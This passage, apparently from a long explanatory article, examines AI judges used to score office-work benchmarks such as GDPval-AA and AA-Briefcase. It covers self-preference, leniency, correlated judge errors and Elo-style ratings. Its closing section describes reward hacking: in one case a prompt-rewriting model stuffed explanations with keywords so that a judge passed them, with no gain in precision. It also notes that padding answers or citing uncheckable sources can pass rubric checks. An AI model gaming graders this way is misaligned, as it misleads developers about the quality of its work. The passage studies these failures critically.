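Unlike a plain rubric, this rule makes length risky. Suppose each factual claim in a memo independently has a 0.5% chance of being a material hallucination. A memo with 100 claims would then have a 61% chance of containing no material hallucinations, while a memo with 200 claims would have only a 37% chance. A model that pads its work with extra facts might meet a few more criteria, but it would also be more likely to lose all credit.

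## Do automated graders favour work written by AI?

An automated grader can favour AI work in two ways. The first is self-preference, where the grader favours work from its own model or model family more than the quality justifies, which raises one developer's scores. The grader may also favour AI work in general over human work. In GDPval, which compares every model's work with a human professional's, that would raise every model's win rate.

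Suppose a grader agrees with the experts, except that it picks the model's work in 20% of the cases where they prefer the human's. A model that experts prefer 40% of the time would then score 52% and appear to beat professionals. A model that experts prefer 20% of the time would score 36%. The order of the models wouldn't change, so the ranking wouldn't reveal the bias. When a grader compares two models' work, as in GDPval-AA, this preference has no effect because both deliverables are AI work.

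A grader may favour AI work in general, and may also favour work by models from its own developer. A tester can separate these two effects by taking the win rate the grader gives each model and subtracting the win rate experts give it. Suppose a grader built on an OpenAI model gives Claude and Gemini win rates 6 points higher than experts do, and gives GPT-5 a win rate 14 points higher. If nothing else distorts the scores, the 6 points that all three models share are a preference for AI work, and GPT-5's extra 8 points are self-preference.

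### Does OpenAI's grader favour OpenAI's models?

OpenAI has not published these differences for GDPval, only agreement rates. Its GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to Panickssery and colleagues' (2024) finding that models often favour their own responses.

An agreement rate can't show whether a grader favours work written by AI, because it doesn't show which side the grader's errors favour. Suppose experts prefer a model's work in 40 of 100 comparisons with human work, and the grader reverses 30 of their verdicts, so that agreement is 70%. If it reverses 15 in each direction, the model's win rate stays at 40%. If it turns 25 losses into wins and 5 wins into losses, the win rate rises to 60%.

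The results don't fit well with another possible explanation, that agreement falls when the AI's work is closer in quality to the professionals'. The experts did agree less with each other on stronger models. But Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to matching the professionals, so the grader's agreement with the experts should have been lowest for Claude. Instead, the grader came nearest to the experts' level of agreement on models from companies other than its own developer, including Claude.

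Closer contests should also narrow the gap between the two agreement rates. In the simple model of errors used earlier, where an expert is right with probability *p* and the grader with probability *g*,

gap = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *g*)

With *p* = 0.82 and *g* = 0.75, the gap is 4.5 points. If harder comparisons lowered both probabilities by 0.12, the gap would shrink to 2.8 points. The gap was wider for OpenAI's models than for the others, so the difficulty of the comparisons is probably not the whole explanation.

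A grader built on GPT-5 could inflate the scores of OpenAI's models for reasons other than a preference for GPT-5's style. It may misread a table in the same way as the model it is grading and so accept the wrong figure. Its software may also hide display faults in OpenAI's files that the experts could see. The only clue to the direction of any bias comes from the Inspect Evals run, where the grader's score was 14 points higher than the experts' score. GPT-5's different tools may explain part of that gap. A similar run with Claude would help show whether the gap is specific to OpenAI's models.

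### Self-preference or leniency?

Some judges give everyone high marks, which can look like self-preference if the only comparison is with a stricter judge. In *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write illustrated explanations of school maths and science problems. Their usual judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which also ranked first among the models tested. To check for self-preference, they also had GPT-5 score the explanations for 20 of the problems.

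| Author of the explanations | GPT-5's score | Gemini's score | GPT-5's score minus Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 61.2 | +20.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 79.6 | 88.8 | −9.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74.6 | 67.8 | +6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 | +9.4 |

GPT-5 ranked its own explanations first of the five, while Gemini ranked them last. Bi and colleagues treat the differences in the last column as each judge's self-preference, which is 20.6 points for GPT-5 and 9.2 for Gemini. They kept Gemini as the judge partly because its figure was less than half of GPT-5's.

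But GPT-5 was also the more lenient judge. For the three models that neither company made, its scores were 4.6 points higher on average. This leniency inflates the estimate of GPT-5's self-preference and hides part of Gemini's:

GPT-5: 20.6 − 4.6 = 16.0 points

Gemini: 9.2 + 4.6 = 13.8 points

After this correction, the two judges look almost equally biased. But the correction is too simple, because GPT-5 was not equally lenient towards every model. Its scores for Kimi, Qwen and Claude span only 6 points, while Gemini's scores for the same three span nearly 18. GPT-5 gives weak work higher scores than Gemini does, and strong work lower ones.

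A straight line fitted to those three pairs of scores allows for this. It predicts that GPT-5 would give about 72 to work that Gemini scored at 61.2, but GPT-5 gave its own explanations 81.8, about 10 points more. It also predicts that Gemini would give about 83.5 to work that GPT-5 scored at 79.6, but Gemini gave its own explanations 88.8, about 5 points more. Three models are too few to put much trust in the line, but changing the assumption about leniency was enough to reduce the estimate for GPT-5 from 21 points to 10.

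No experts scored the explanations in this comparison. If experts also ranked GPT-5's explanations the best of the five, GPT-5's high marks for its own work would be accurate, and Gemini's marks would be the inaccurate ones.

### Tests that found little self-preference

In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They tested whether AI advice to religious believers is consistent with the believers' faith. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the advice of five models from −1 to +1. When the models hadn't been told the user's religion, Gemini gave its own advice an average of 0.119, while Opus gave Gemini's advice 0.087. Kadous and colleagues call the difference of 0.03 a real but small bias.

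Most of the difference may come from Gemini's general leniency. The two judges' scores differed by 0.04 even on Inkling, a Thinking Machines model unrelated to either judge. Across the three models from other developers, Gemini's scores averaged 0.018 higher than Opus's. Subtracting this leaves a self-preference of 0.014, less than 1% of the two-point scale. The same calculation shows Opus favouring Claude Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, by 0.020. Both judges ranked the five models in the same order.

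Artificial Analysis also checked for self-preference in its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, where GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 judge the work. It found "minimal bias" towards each judge's own model family, but its methodology gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the bias is half a point or three points, which would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

FaithfulBench gave its judges written guidance on which way sound advice should go in each scenario, and Harvey LAB-AA used pass-or-fail criteria. In EduIllustrate, the judges scored broad qualities such as "pedagogical effectiveness" from 0 to 5, which leaves more room for taste. That may explain the different results, but the studies also used different models and kinds of work. A pairwise grader that only chooses the better deliverable has at least as much room for taste as the judges in EduIllustrate.

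### Do graders prefer AI writing to expert writing?

Comparing AI judges with one another can't reveal a preference for AI work that they all share, so a test for one must include human work. In October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues ran such a test on academic papers, reported in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They took a well-regarded paper, removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original section.

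GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote sections and judged them. Depending on the pairing, the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the sections were of similar length, so neither order nor length explains much of this preference. Self-preference can't fully explain it either, because the judges also preferred sections written by the other company's model.

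Rubrics made the preference stronger. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section, and with these rubrics the model's version scored higher than the human author's 100% of the time. The rubrics tended to list the paper's specific claims, methods and results. A model that summarised the whole paper in its introduction met more of these criteria than a human author who had deliberately left details for later sections.

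Li and colleagues then fitted the rubrics to expert writing. They had another model, Kimi-K2.6, repeatedly revise the instructions used to generate the rubrics. In each round, it was given how far human sections scored above or below AI sections, along with examples where the rubrics had favoured the AI. It then had to propose changes that would favour the human sections for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

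The process used 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which the researchers held back for checking. On those five, the human sections began 4.2 points behind the AI sections and at best finished 2.76 points ahead. Most of the change came from harsher marking of the AI sections. Their average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The fitted rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and staying within the section's purpose. The human sections also came out ahead when Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Opus judge with these rubrics.

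### Is the preference a bias?

The judges' 63.5% to 84.6% preference for the AI sections would show a bias only if experts chose those sections less often. Li and colleagues assumed that the published human sections were better and did not have experts compare them blind with the AI sections. If experts had chosen the AI section half the time, the bias would be between 13.5 and 34.6 percentage points. If they had chosen it 70% of the time, the bias would be at most 14.6 points, and in some pairings the judges would have favoured AI writing less than the experts did.

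The assumption is reasonable for carefully chosen papers, but it may not hold for professional work. In the 2026 GDPval poster, experts judged the top model's work at least as good as the professional's about 74% of the time, so a grader that often prefers such a model's work may be right.

The fitted rubrics don't settle whether automated graders favour work written by AI, because the fitting process treated human authorship as proof of quality. The judge could have learned to recognise AI writing instead of poor writing. The instruction to ignore superficial signs of AI authorship reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a habit can be typical of AI and harmless to the reader.

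There is some evidence that the rubrics capture real quality. Li and colleagues trained a model to score well on them, then compared its sections blind with the original model's, using their own papers. They preferred the trained model's sections by 16 to 2. But this was a small comparison between two AI systems, and the judges had designed the method.

The reversal also did not hold in every later test. Li and colleagues produced three sets of fitted rubrics and used GPT-5.6 to apply them to ten models, with the human score fixed at 10 for each set. On the second set, eight of the ten models scored higher than the human authors, and GPT-5.6 itself scored highest with 11.5. Rubrics that favour human writing over one model's writing when applied by one judge may therefore not do so with other models or judges.

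It is unknown whether OpenAI's grader has a similar preference for AI work. It agrees relatively closely with experts on work by other companies' models. This is weak evidence against a large preference, which would have caused extra disagreements on that work too. But a grader with such a bias could still agree with experts as often as they agree with each other if it were otherwise more consistent than a single expert.

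### What a judge panel can fix

A judge panel combines graders from different developers. For Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of all three judges on the panel. For AA-Briefcase, its test of multi-week office projects, one judge drawn from a panel of three decides each check or comparison. Using one judge costs about a third as much as using all three and gives the same average bias, but the results are noisier.

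Averaging scores from a panel of judges from different developers reduces the effect of self-preference. Suppose that GPT, Gemini and Claude judges each add 12 points to the scores of their own family. With GPT as the only judge, OpenAI's models get an unearned 12-point advantage over all others. With the three judges' scores averaged, models from all three families gain 4 points, so the bias no longer affects the order among them. Models from developers without a judge on the panel, such as DeepSeek, are still at a 4-point disadvantage. If the judges' self-preferences differ in size, some bias also remains among the three families.

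Testers could instead bar each judge from scoring its own model family. This removes self-preference, but models would then face different sets of judges, and one could score higher or lower because its judges were lenient or strict. In EduIllustrate, the scores given by GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 4.6 points on average, even for models from other companies. Testers would therefore also have to correct for differences in leniency.

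Using a panel of judges doesn't remove a preference they all share. If three judges each add 12 points to AI work when comparing it with human work, their average score for it will also be 12 points higher. In Li and colleagues' test of paper sections, both judges preferred the AI versions, so combining their judgments would have given the same result.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The same problem applies to ordinary errors. Suppose that each of three judges picks the wrong deliverable 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

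3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The panel makes about half as many errors as one judge. Suppose that 10% of the comparisons contain a trap that fools every judge, such as a confident but false statement about a regulation. On the rest, the judges err independently, at a rate that keeps each judge's total error rate at 20%. The table shows how often the majority is wrong as the share of comparisons with traps grows.

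| Comparisons that fool every judge | One judge | Panel of three | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| 15% | 20% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Adding judges brings the error rate close to zero if their errors are independent, but if they share errors, the rate can't fall below the proportion of comparisons that every judge gets wrong.

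Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. If errors were independent, only 1.5% of the three-grader panel's unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 14% with 10% traps. A tester who sends only split verdicts to human experts would miss all of these errors.

In practice, AI judges' errors are far from independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges on 5,003 rubric judgments that people had also made, covering chemistry answers, student essays, chatbot replies and other texts. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 cases in which Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, then checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged them.

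The three models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected figure would be about 50%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other work with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors 94.8% of the time. With a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

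These figures cover only the classifiers' most confident errors, so they overstate the overlap in a typical set of errors. Across all of Jev's errors on graded scales, the language models gave the same answer as Jev more often than expected in all seven datasets, by 9 points in one and 19 to 34 in the others. The human labels are also uncertain. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on work rated by several people, the raters had disagreed on 62. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions that the AI judges share.

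Even so, in all seven datasets the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. High agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In FaithfulBench, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.83, which suggests that neither judge's scores are unusual but doesn't show that a priest or a rabbi would agree with them.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested panels and found that a panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. They suggest shared training data may be one cause, since developers sometimes use one company's model to produce training data for another. The Decider, for example, learned partly from labels written by an OpenAI model.

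The problem may grow as judges improve. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies, so a new judge may add little to a panel even if it is better than earlier ones.

When choosing a panel, it matters which cases each judge gets wrong, and judges from different developers may still get the same cases wrong. On one set of essays by language learners, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 52.8% of the cases that the Decider had judged correctly, but in only 9.4% of those the Decider had got wrong. Testers can discover this overlap only by comparing both judges with human verdicts on the same work.

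## What do rankings based only on automated graders measure?

GDPval-AA ranks AI models on the 220 public tasks in GDPval's gold subset. Artificial Analysis runs it with AI judges that compare one model's deliverable with another's, and no expert takes part. The ranking therefore measures which models' work a few AI judges prefer, although people often misread it as a measure of how good that work is compared with a professional's.

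### How GDPval-AA compares two models

Each model attempts each task once. It works in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's software for running models as agents, where it can run code, search the web and open web pages. It has up to 250 turns and can give up on a task. A turn is one message from the model, including any tool calls.

Artificial Analysis describes the grading in the current version, 2.1, as follows.

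1. The software picks two models' submissions for the same task. At first it spreads each model's matches evenly over tasks, judges and opponents. Once it has rough ratings, it mostly pairs models with similar ones.
2. It randomly labels the submissions A and B, which hides the models' names and keeps either model from always coming first.
3. It converts documents, slides and spreadsheets into both text and images.
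4. One of three judges receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, and decides which submission answers the request better. The judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. If a task includes audio or video, Gemini always judges it, because it can process those formats directly.

These judges have less information than OpenAI's grader. The list of what they receive includes neither the rubric nor the professional's deliverable, and they read converted files instead of running code on the originals. A faulty formula in a workbook can affect the verdict only if the conversion keeps formulas. GDPval-AA does cover the sound and music tasks that OpenAI's grader handles badly, but a single judge's preferences decide the result on those tasks.

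Pairing models of similar strength reduces the number of matches needed to rank them, because a match between equals gives about three times as much statistical information as one that the favourite wins 91% of the time. But automated graders and experts are also most likely to disagree on close matches.

### From verdicts to ratings

Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each model one number and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two models' numbers. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is

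A's expected win share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A tie counts as half a win. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded verdicts most likely, and these ratings give a predicted result even for two models that were never compared. If model A wins 64% of its matches against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. The predicted win rate for A against C is then 76%.

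Only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. To set the scale, version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The table uses late November 2026 ratings from the ranking's web page, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, with every model at its maximum reasoning setting where it has one.

| Model | Place | Rating | Expected win share of Claude Opus 5.5 against it |
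|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1866 | – |
| Muse Wonder Full | 2 | 1857 | 51.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 1856 | 51.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6 | 1830 | 55.2% |
| Qwen4 Max | 7 | 1809 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 1730 | 68.6% |

The nine-point lead at the top corresponds to little more than one extra win per hundred matches. The lead may not exist, because both ratings have a 95% interval of about ±25 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is about ±36 points, so Opus's true win share against Muse Wonder Full could be from 46% to 56%. By the same calculation, the ranking can't separate first place from sixth.

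The real uncertainty may be larger than the reported intervals. About 740 independent matches against equally strong opponents would give a margin of 25 points, but these matches aren't independent. Each model has only one deliverable per task, so an unusually poor one can lose many matches. Artificial Analysis calculates its intervals with a sandwich estimator, which tolerates some mismatch between the statistical model and the data. It doesn't say whether it groups the matches by task, which would account for the dependence between them. The intervals also don't account for any bias in the judges.

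The ranking also depends on Stirrup. An earlier table, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, included some ordinary chatbots. In that table, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rating of 1452 in Stirrup but 1319 in Anthropic's chat app. Although both nominally use the same model, the gap corresponds to the Stirrup version winning 68% of comparisons between them.

### Allowing for mistaken judges

Version 2.1 uses an extension called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges that make mistakes. In its standard form, a judge picks the stronger submission with probability *g* and the weaker one otherwise. If *p* is A's expected win share from the Elo formula, then

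share of verdicts for A = *gp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)

This is the same shrinkage towards 50% that random errors cause in a win rate. Suppose that A is 200 points stronger than B and *g* is 0.9. A would win 76% of matches under a perfect judge but only 71% under this judge. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would treat 71% as the true win rate and estimate the gap at about 154 points, while Crowd-BT would restore it to 200.

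Artificial Analysis estimates the quality of its automated judges from their past verdicts, without using any expert verdicts. The method can detect careless judges because they pick very weak models over very strong ones more often than the ratings can explain. But it can't detect a bias that the judges apply consistently. If all three judges always preferred longer reports, the fit would treat length as strength and could rate the judges as excellent. "Quality" here therefore means consistency, and a judge can score highly on it while disagreeing with every accountant who reads the same spreadsheets.

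### The changing scale

GDPval-AA became part of the company's main score, the Intelligence Index, in January 2026. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, and GPT-5.2 led with a rating of 1428. By early June, its rating had risen to 1467, but it had long since lost the lead. GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a rating of exactly 1000 with no margin of error, which suggests that its rating was fixed to set the scale.

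Gemini models didn't rank at the top, even though Gemini was the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 58th in the June table. Another judge might have ranked it even lower, but any self-preference was too weak to offset whatever in its work lowered its ranking.

Version 2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on June 16, replaced the single judge with a panel, raised the limit from 100 turns to 250, and set human performance at 1000. Claude Opus 4.8's rating fell from 1890 two weeks earlier to 1638, and GPT-5.5's fell from 1769 to 1531, although neither model had become worse. The gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 121 points to 107, so Opus's expected win share against GPT-5.5 went from 67% to 65%.

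Ratings could also change within a version. Claude Fable 5 led version 2 at its launch with 1818 points but had about 1756 by July, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale to make ratings more stable as new models joined. Version 2.1 then used DeepSeek as the fixed point. Its published method mentions no human baseline, so a reader can't tell from a rating of 1866 whether the judges would prefer the model's work to a professional's.

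The ranking is also no longer part of the Intelligence Index. In June it counted for 20% of the index, more than any other test. In September the company doubled the weight of tests with private material to 40%, to make the index harder for AI developers to game, and added AA-Briefcase, its own private test of office work. Version 5.0, released later that autumn, dropped GDPval-AA. The company lists the removal in its methodology without giving a reason. A likely reason is the move towards private tests, since anyone can download the gold subset and train a model on it.

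### Ethan Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, said much earlier, in April 2026, that the ranking was "not a good benchmark" and "needs to stop being reported", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), an AI-written news report. He objected that having Gemini 3.1 judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing", but otherwise praised Artificial Analysis for its transparency.

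Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that on the day version 2 was announced, he again objected to AI judges and public questions, and also said it was unclear how the company had established the human rating.

Using a panel of three AI judges only partly addresses the objection to AI judges, because it can't remove a preference that all three share. The objection to public questions is also fair, but it applies to expert grading too, since experts would also overrate a model that had been trained on the same 220 tasks.

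His point about the human rating may be the most serious, because a shared preference for AI work would push every model further above the human baseline. On version 2's scale, Claude Opus 4.8 was 638 points above that baseline, so the judges should prefer its work to a professional's in 97.5% of matches. Nobody can tell how much of that lead reflects better work without knowing how the company rated the human work and how experts would have judged the same pairs.

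### A rough check against experts

Artificial Analysis checks some of its graders against people, but its methodology for GDPval-AA cites no comparison with expert verdicts. In August 2026 it adopted a new grader for several other tests, which it had selected for "strong agreement with human judgment" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The table is a crude comparison of published scores. It lists five OpenAI models' GDPval scores from expert graders beside the models' GDPval-AA ratings from early June 2026. The expert scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 include ties.

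| Model | Experts' score against professionals | GDPval-AA rating, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1008 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 753 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1294 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1467 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 1674 |

The automated ranking puts nine of the ten possible pairs of models in the same order as the experts do. However, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in that order, and almost any test on which newer models do better would rank them correctly. Only o3 and o4-mini came out in the same month, and the automated ranking reverses the experts' order for that pair. It puts o4-mini 255 points ahead, which implies that o4-mini should win 81% of matches against o3. The automated graders may not have caused this reversal, because OpenAI and Artificial Analysis gave the models different tools and possibly different reasoning settings.

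The same scores can be used to check the human baseline. On the version 1 scale, GPT-5.2 scored 302 points below GPT-5.5. In version 2, GPT-5.5 scored 531 points above human work. If the gap between the two models was the same in version 2, GPT-5.2 would have scored 229 points above human work, with an expected win share of 79%. Experts gave GPT-5.2 a win share of 70.9%, even with ties counted as full wins. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 92%, compared with 83.0% from experts.

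So the AI judges seem to place the models further above professionals than experts do, as they would if they preferred AI work. This estimate is uncertain because it combines two versions of the ranking that used different judges, and because Stirrup may have helped the models produce better work than OpenAI's tools did. Artificial Analysis could test for a difference between AI judges and experts directly by having experts compare a few hundred of the pairs that its AI judges have already compared.

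### Separate scores for correctness, analysis and presentation

In GDPval-AA, judges make a single overall choice, while AA-Briefcase scores correctness, analysis and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis says in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) that it wanted to expose work that looks polished but is wrong or poorly reasoned.

The benchmark has 91 private tasks in four simulated projects. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey built them, with thousands of emails and Slack messages that sometimes contradict one another. Artificial Analysis grades each deliverable in three ways:

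- **Rubric:** A judge decides whether the deliverable passes each check, such as using the right evidence or reaching the right conclusion.
- **Analytical quality:** A judge compares two models' deliverables and picks the one with the deeper and better-supported analysis.
- **Presentation:** A judge picks the more professionally presented of two deliverables.

The same judge always handles a given rubric check, so a lenient judge is lenient to every model on that check. The rubric judges see only the submission, not the source files, and are instructed not to fail a citation merely because they can't open its source. A model could therefore pass a check with a specific, well-formed citation to something the source doesn't contain.

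To combine the parts, the company turns the rubric results into artificial matches between models. A fixed comparison decides each match, presumably in favour of the submission that passes more checks. The Crowd-BT fit treats these matches as free of judge error, and estimates judge quality separately for analysis and presentation. Assuming no judge error is reasonable for the comparison, but a judge still had to decide each check it uses.

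The separate scores are more informative than the combined rating. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. They also looked at images of their own work far more often than the other models did, an average of 21 times per task for Fable 5 and 12 for Opus 4.8, compared with about once in ten tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

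Unlike an Elo rating, which only compares models with each other, the rubric also shows how many of a task's checks each model passed. Fable 5 passed every check on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model passed more than half of the checks. A model can therefore lead a ranking by a wide margin and still rarely produce work that a manager could send out unchanged.

The two rankings order some models differently. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1811 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 1672, which gives Sonnet an expected win share of 69% against Kimi. On GDPval-AA, Kimi is 18 points ahead of Sonnet. The intervals on AA-Briefcase are only about ten points either way, so chance can't explain the difference. Kimi may do worse on long projects, score lower on the rubric, or have been trained more on tasks like GDPval's public ones.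 Separate ratings for the three parts would help show which of these explanations is right.

### Which GDPval scores come from experts?

Several kinds of number go by the name "GDPval", and some of them look alike.

OpenAI's original GDPval results, from September 2025, came from experts. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2 also attributes that model's 70.9% rate of wins or ties against professionals to "expert human judges." OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4 on the same measure. Mollick described GPT-5.4's result as the verdict of independent experts, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results*. He gave the figure as 82%, probably because he meant the Pro version, which scored 82.0% according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*.

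| Reported result | Who judged the work | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 70.9% (OpenAI) | Experts | A professional's deliverable |
| GPT-5.4, 83.0% (OpenAI) | Experts, by Mollick's account | A professional's deliverable |
| GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, 47.3% (Inspect Evals) | OpenAI's automated grader | A professional's deliverable |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 88.1% (Singh and colleagues) | An automated grader | A rubric |
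| Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 (Artificial Analysis) | Three AI judges | Other models' deliverables |

Carbon's 88.1% is the share of rubric points it earned, while GPT-5.4's 83.0% is a win rate, so the higher number doesn't show that Carbon is better. Win rates also depend on how ties are counted. If experts call a tie in 10% of comparisons, a model exactly as good as the professionals will score 55% on wins or ties, not 50%.

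People still mix up the two tests, even though a four-digit rating can't be a win rate. Artificial Analysis did so itself on its June leaderboard, where it wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 "scores the highest on GDPval" with 1890. A reader could easily conclude that experts had judged Opus's work.

Mollick used GPT-5.4's result to estimate that the model saves 4 hours and 38 minutes on a seven-hour task. A simple calculation gives a similar saving of about 4 hours and 44 minutes, assuming the professional spends an hour reviewing the model's work and redoes the task in the 18% of cases where it falls short. This calculation requires the probability that the model's work is at least as good as a professional's, which a rating of 1866 doesn't provide, however many matches the AI judges have decided.

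## What happens when developers optimise against the grader?

A developer optimises against a grader by changing a model, its instructions or its choice of output to raise the grader's score. The developer sees only the total score, which is the sum of quality, bias and chance error, so a rise in bias looks like a rise in quality. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the score rises in ways that don't make the work better in experts' judgement. Researchers who train models usually call this reward hacking.

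### Picking the best of four drafts

The simplest case, called best-of-N selection, involves no training. A model writes several drafts for the same task, the grader scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose that a model writes four drafts, and that quality and bias vary independently from draft to draft. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and there is no chance error. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. The highest of four random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so

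gain in score = 1.03 × √2 = 1.46 units

Quality and bias contribute equally to the differences between scores, so each accounts for half of the gain:

gain in quality = 1.46 ÷ 2 = 0.73 units

Selection is still worthwhile here. Selecting with a perfect grader would have raised quality by 1.03 units, and selecting with the biased one achieves 71% of that. But a developer who trusts the score will believe the work improved twice as much as it did.

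| Drafts per task | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Chance error inflates the score further. If it varies as much as quality and bias each do, picking the highest-scoring of four drafts raises the score by 1.78 units on average, and a third of that is luck. Grading the chosen draft again gives a score 0.59 units lower on average, which reveals the luck but not the bias.

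### Why training can lower quality

Selection can't lower average quality in this example, however large the bias is. Of two drafts with the same bias, the better one gets the higher score. Since bias is unrelated to quality, selection favours better work at every level of bias.

Optimisation can lower the quality of work when features that harm the work also raise the grader's score. Suppose adding a page of marginal points to a memo lowers its quality by 1 unit and raises the grader's bias by 3. The score rises by 2 units, so optimisation favours the extra page.

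This mistake can also happen with best-of-N selection, but that method only chooses among drafts the model already writes, whereas training changes what the model writes. Each round of training builds on the last, so the memo can grow page by page to a length the original model would never have produced. Padding also remains easy to add after the easy improvements in quality run out.

### From choosing a version to reinforcement learning

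Choosing between finished versions of a model is the weakest form of optimisation against a grader. A developer usually has only a few versions to choose from, and averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the chance error. The remaining danger is that the grader is biased towards one version.

Tuning prompts is a wider search, because each score can guide the next attempt. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that reviewed contracts and explained the problems it found. One AI model repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions, and an AI judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the rewriting model exploited this by making the system begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more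 precise at finding defects. The compliance tests in this field report had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a jump that large with no gain in precision is hard to explain except by the keywords.

Best-of-N selection optimises against the grader in every task, and more strongly as the number of drafts grows. With only four drafts, the effect may be weaker than that of a long search for prompts. Selection can also bring real gains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that it improved answers to medical and scientific questions. It may also account for part of GPT-5's 5-point gain with GDPval's experts.

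Reinforcement learning puts the most pressure on the grader. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, often 16, and the grader scores them all. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A grader that is equally lenient to every answer does no harm, because only differences within the group affect training. But a small bias towards one style pushes the model towards that style in every group. In one of the medical experiments below, the grader scored about a million answers.

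### Earlier work on reward models

Developers met this problem before they began training models on rubrics. They often trained chatbots with a reward model, a grader that learns from people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer, much as OpenAI's trained grader predicts experts' verdicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023, according to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). As training against a reward model continued, the answers' scores on a separate "gold" standard rose and then fell.

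Researchers tried combining several reward models, so that a trick had to work on all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

### Rubric training with a weak grader and a strong one

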